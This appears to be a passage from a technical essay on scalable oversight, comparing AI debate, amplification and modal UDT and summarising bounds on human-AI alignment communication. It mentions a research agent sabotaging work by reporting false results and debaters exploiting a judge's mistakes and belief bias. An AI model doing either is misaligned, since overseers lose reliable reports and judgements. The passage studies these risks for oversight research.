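A vote among twelve studies, eight of them in favour, is fairly robust. Overturning two of the eight removes the majority, and if we choose the two at random, each of the eight has a 1 in 4 chance of being overturned. A 25% error per study can thus change the conclusion every time, so ρ = 4. In a chain of ten steps that must all be right, a 1% chance of error per step can add up to 10%, so ρ = 10. Alice may lose with such a delicate argument even if it is correct, because the protocol can't distinguish it from an obfuscated one. The protocol is designed this way because rejecting a true argument is safer than accepting a false one.

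The number of calls Bob makes to Alice's strategy grows in proportion to q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², where q is the number of subclaims per round and n is the length of the question. With ten subclaims, the factor 2^(3q) alone is about a billion. To separate honest from dishonest strategies, η must be smaller than 1/ρ^(d+1). For ρ = 4 and d = 10, that limit is about one in four million, so the factor 1/η² exceeds 10¹³. The protocol is efficient only for robust arguments with few subclaims per round and few levels.

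The first preprint's definition of sensitivity, which used conditional probabilities, contained an error that affected the main theorem. Three additional authors found and corrected it in a July 2026 revision. Barnes had already commented on the first version, under Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). She was impressed by the formal work but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts.

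The evidence from language models is mixed. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, earlier experiments with language models as both debaters and judges gave some positive signs that debate makes judgements more accurate on standard datasets. Prover-estimator debate did worse in an end-to-end trial that used reinforcement learning to train the models on long multiple-choice questions with known answers. The training failed in ways that a lack of scale doesn't fully explain, and the failures corresponded to violations of the theory's assumptions.

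Even a debate theorem that holds in practice would be only part of a safety case. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The argument that the agent is safe needs four claims: the agent has become good at debate, good debating implies that it is mostly honest, it stays honest during use, and its work can tolerate some errors. The theorems mainly bear on the second.

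### What the judge can and can't use

| | Modal UDT | Amplification | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence the judge accepts | A proof in PA+φ | The assistant's subanswers | The judge's own view of the disputed point |
| What takes the place of soundness | Nothing: PA is sound and φ is true | Good decomposition by H and accurate subanswers | Reliable judgements and an opponent able to use them |
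| Role of the stronger party | A passive benchmark | An assistant that imitates H's team | An advocate that wants to win |
| Knowledge that nobody can justify to the judge | The agent may settle for $5 | The assistant doesn't learn it from H's team | Its holder may lose or have to admit ignorance |

The third row shows the biggest difference. A rival in the theorem faces the problem alone, and its result is either provable or not, whereas a debater chooses what the judge sees, like the searcher that used a spurious proof to get an agent to take $5 instead of $10. An opposing searcher could have helped by sending a proof that *any* program that takes another action gets $10.

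In debate, an opponent can also exploit the judge's mistakes, because debaters train to find whatever convinces the judge. A false axiom misleads modal UDT only in problems where it matters, and the theorem doesn't include an adversary who searches for such problems. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. They suggest majority votes, better instructions and training for judges. The theorem on doubly-efficient debate allows for judges who vary, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if human judgement is wrong on some set of questions.

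All three approaches can lose useful knowledge. In debate, the judge can reward a player who admits that a question is too hard and successfully defends this admission. Modal UDT has no such option and must act. But debate needs careful rules for admitting ignorance, because it is useless if a player can always win by arguing that nobody can know the answer.

### How much must people tell the AI?

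Modal UDT receives a complete ranking of outcomes before it starts. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much communication agents would need to agree on what matters. In his model, N agents, some human and some AI, start with different beliefs and exchange messages about M objectives. They agree once, with high probability, their expectations for every objective differ by at most ε.

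Nayebi proves that in some cases any method requires on the order of

M·N²·log(1/ε)

bits, even if all the agents are perfectly rational, cooperative and have unlimited computing power. Twice as many objectives need twice as many bits, and twice as many agents need four times as many. In *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi considers the number of objectives the more serious problem, since AI systems only have to agree with people and not with one another.

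With two agents, 1,000 objectives and ε = 1/1,000, the bound is only about 40,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes, up to a constant factor. It becomes prohibitive if the number of objectives is exponentially large, for instance if every possible state of the world needs its own objective. Nayebi's conclusion that nobody can encode "all human values" therefore depends on how far those values can be compressed.

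A stronger bound, on the order of M·N²·(D·ν + log(1/ε)), holds for a narrower class of methods in which the agents first work towards shared starting beliefs and each message changes their beliefs only gradually. Here D is the number of possible states and ν measures how far apart the agents' beliefs are at the start. Even for a world with just 100 independent yes-or-no features, D is about 10³⁰.

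Rare events also make it harder for agents to learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. If two agents' beliefs differ by only ν, they may need roughly 1/ν samples before the first message, or about a billion if ν is one in a billion. Nayebi concludes that overseers can't cover every rare case and should focus on those that matter most for safety.

He also calculates that two agents with limited computing power could need more steps than there are atoms in the universe to agree on a single objective. That figure is an upper bound for one method, so another method might need far fewer steps.

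Nayebi treats amplification and debate as special cases of his framework, but the bounds don't transfer directly to a single debate. The judge only has to decide the point in dispute, not communicate every objective in advance. An AI that has to predict the judge's decisions on every possible question needs much more information about what the judge wants.
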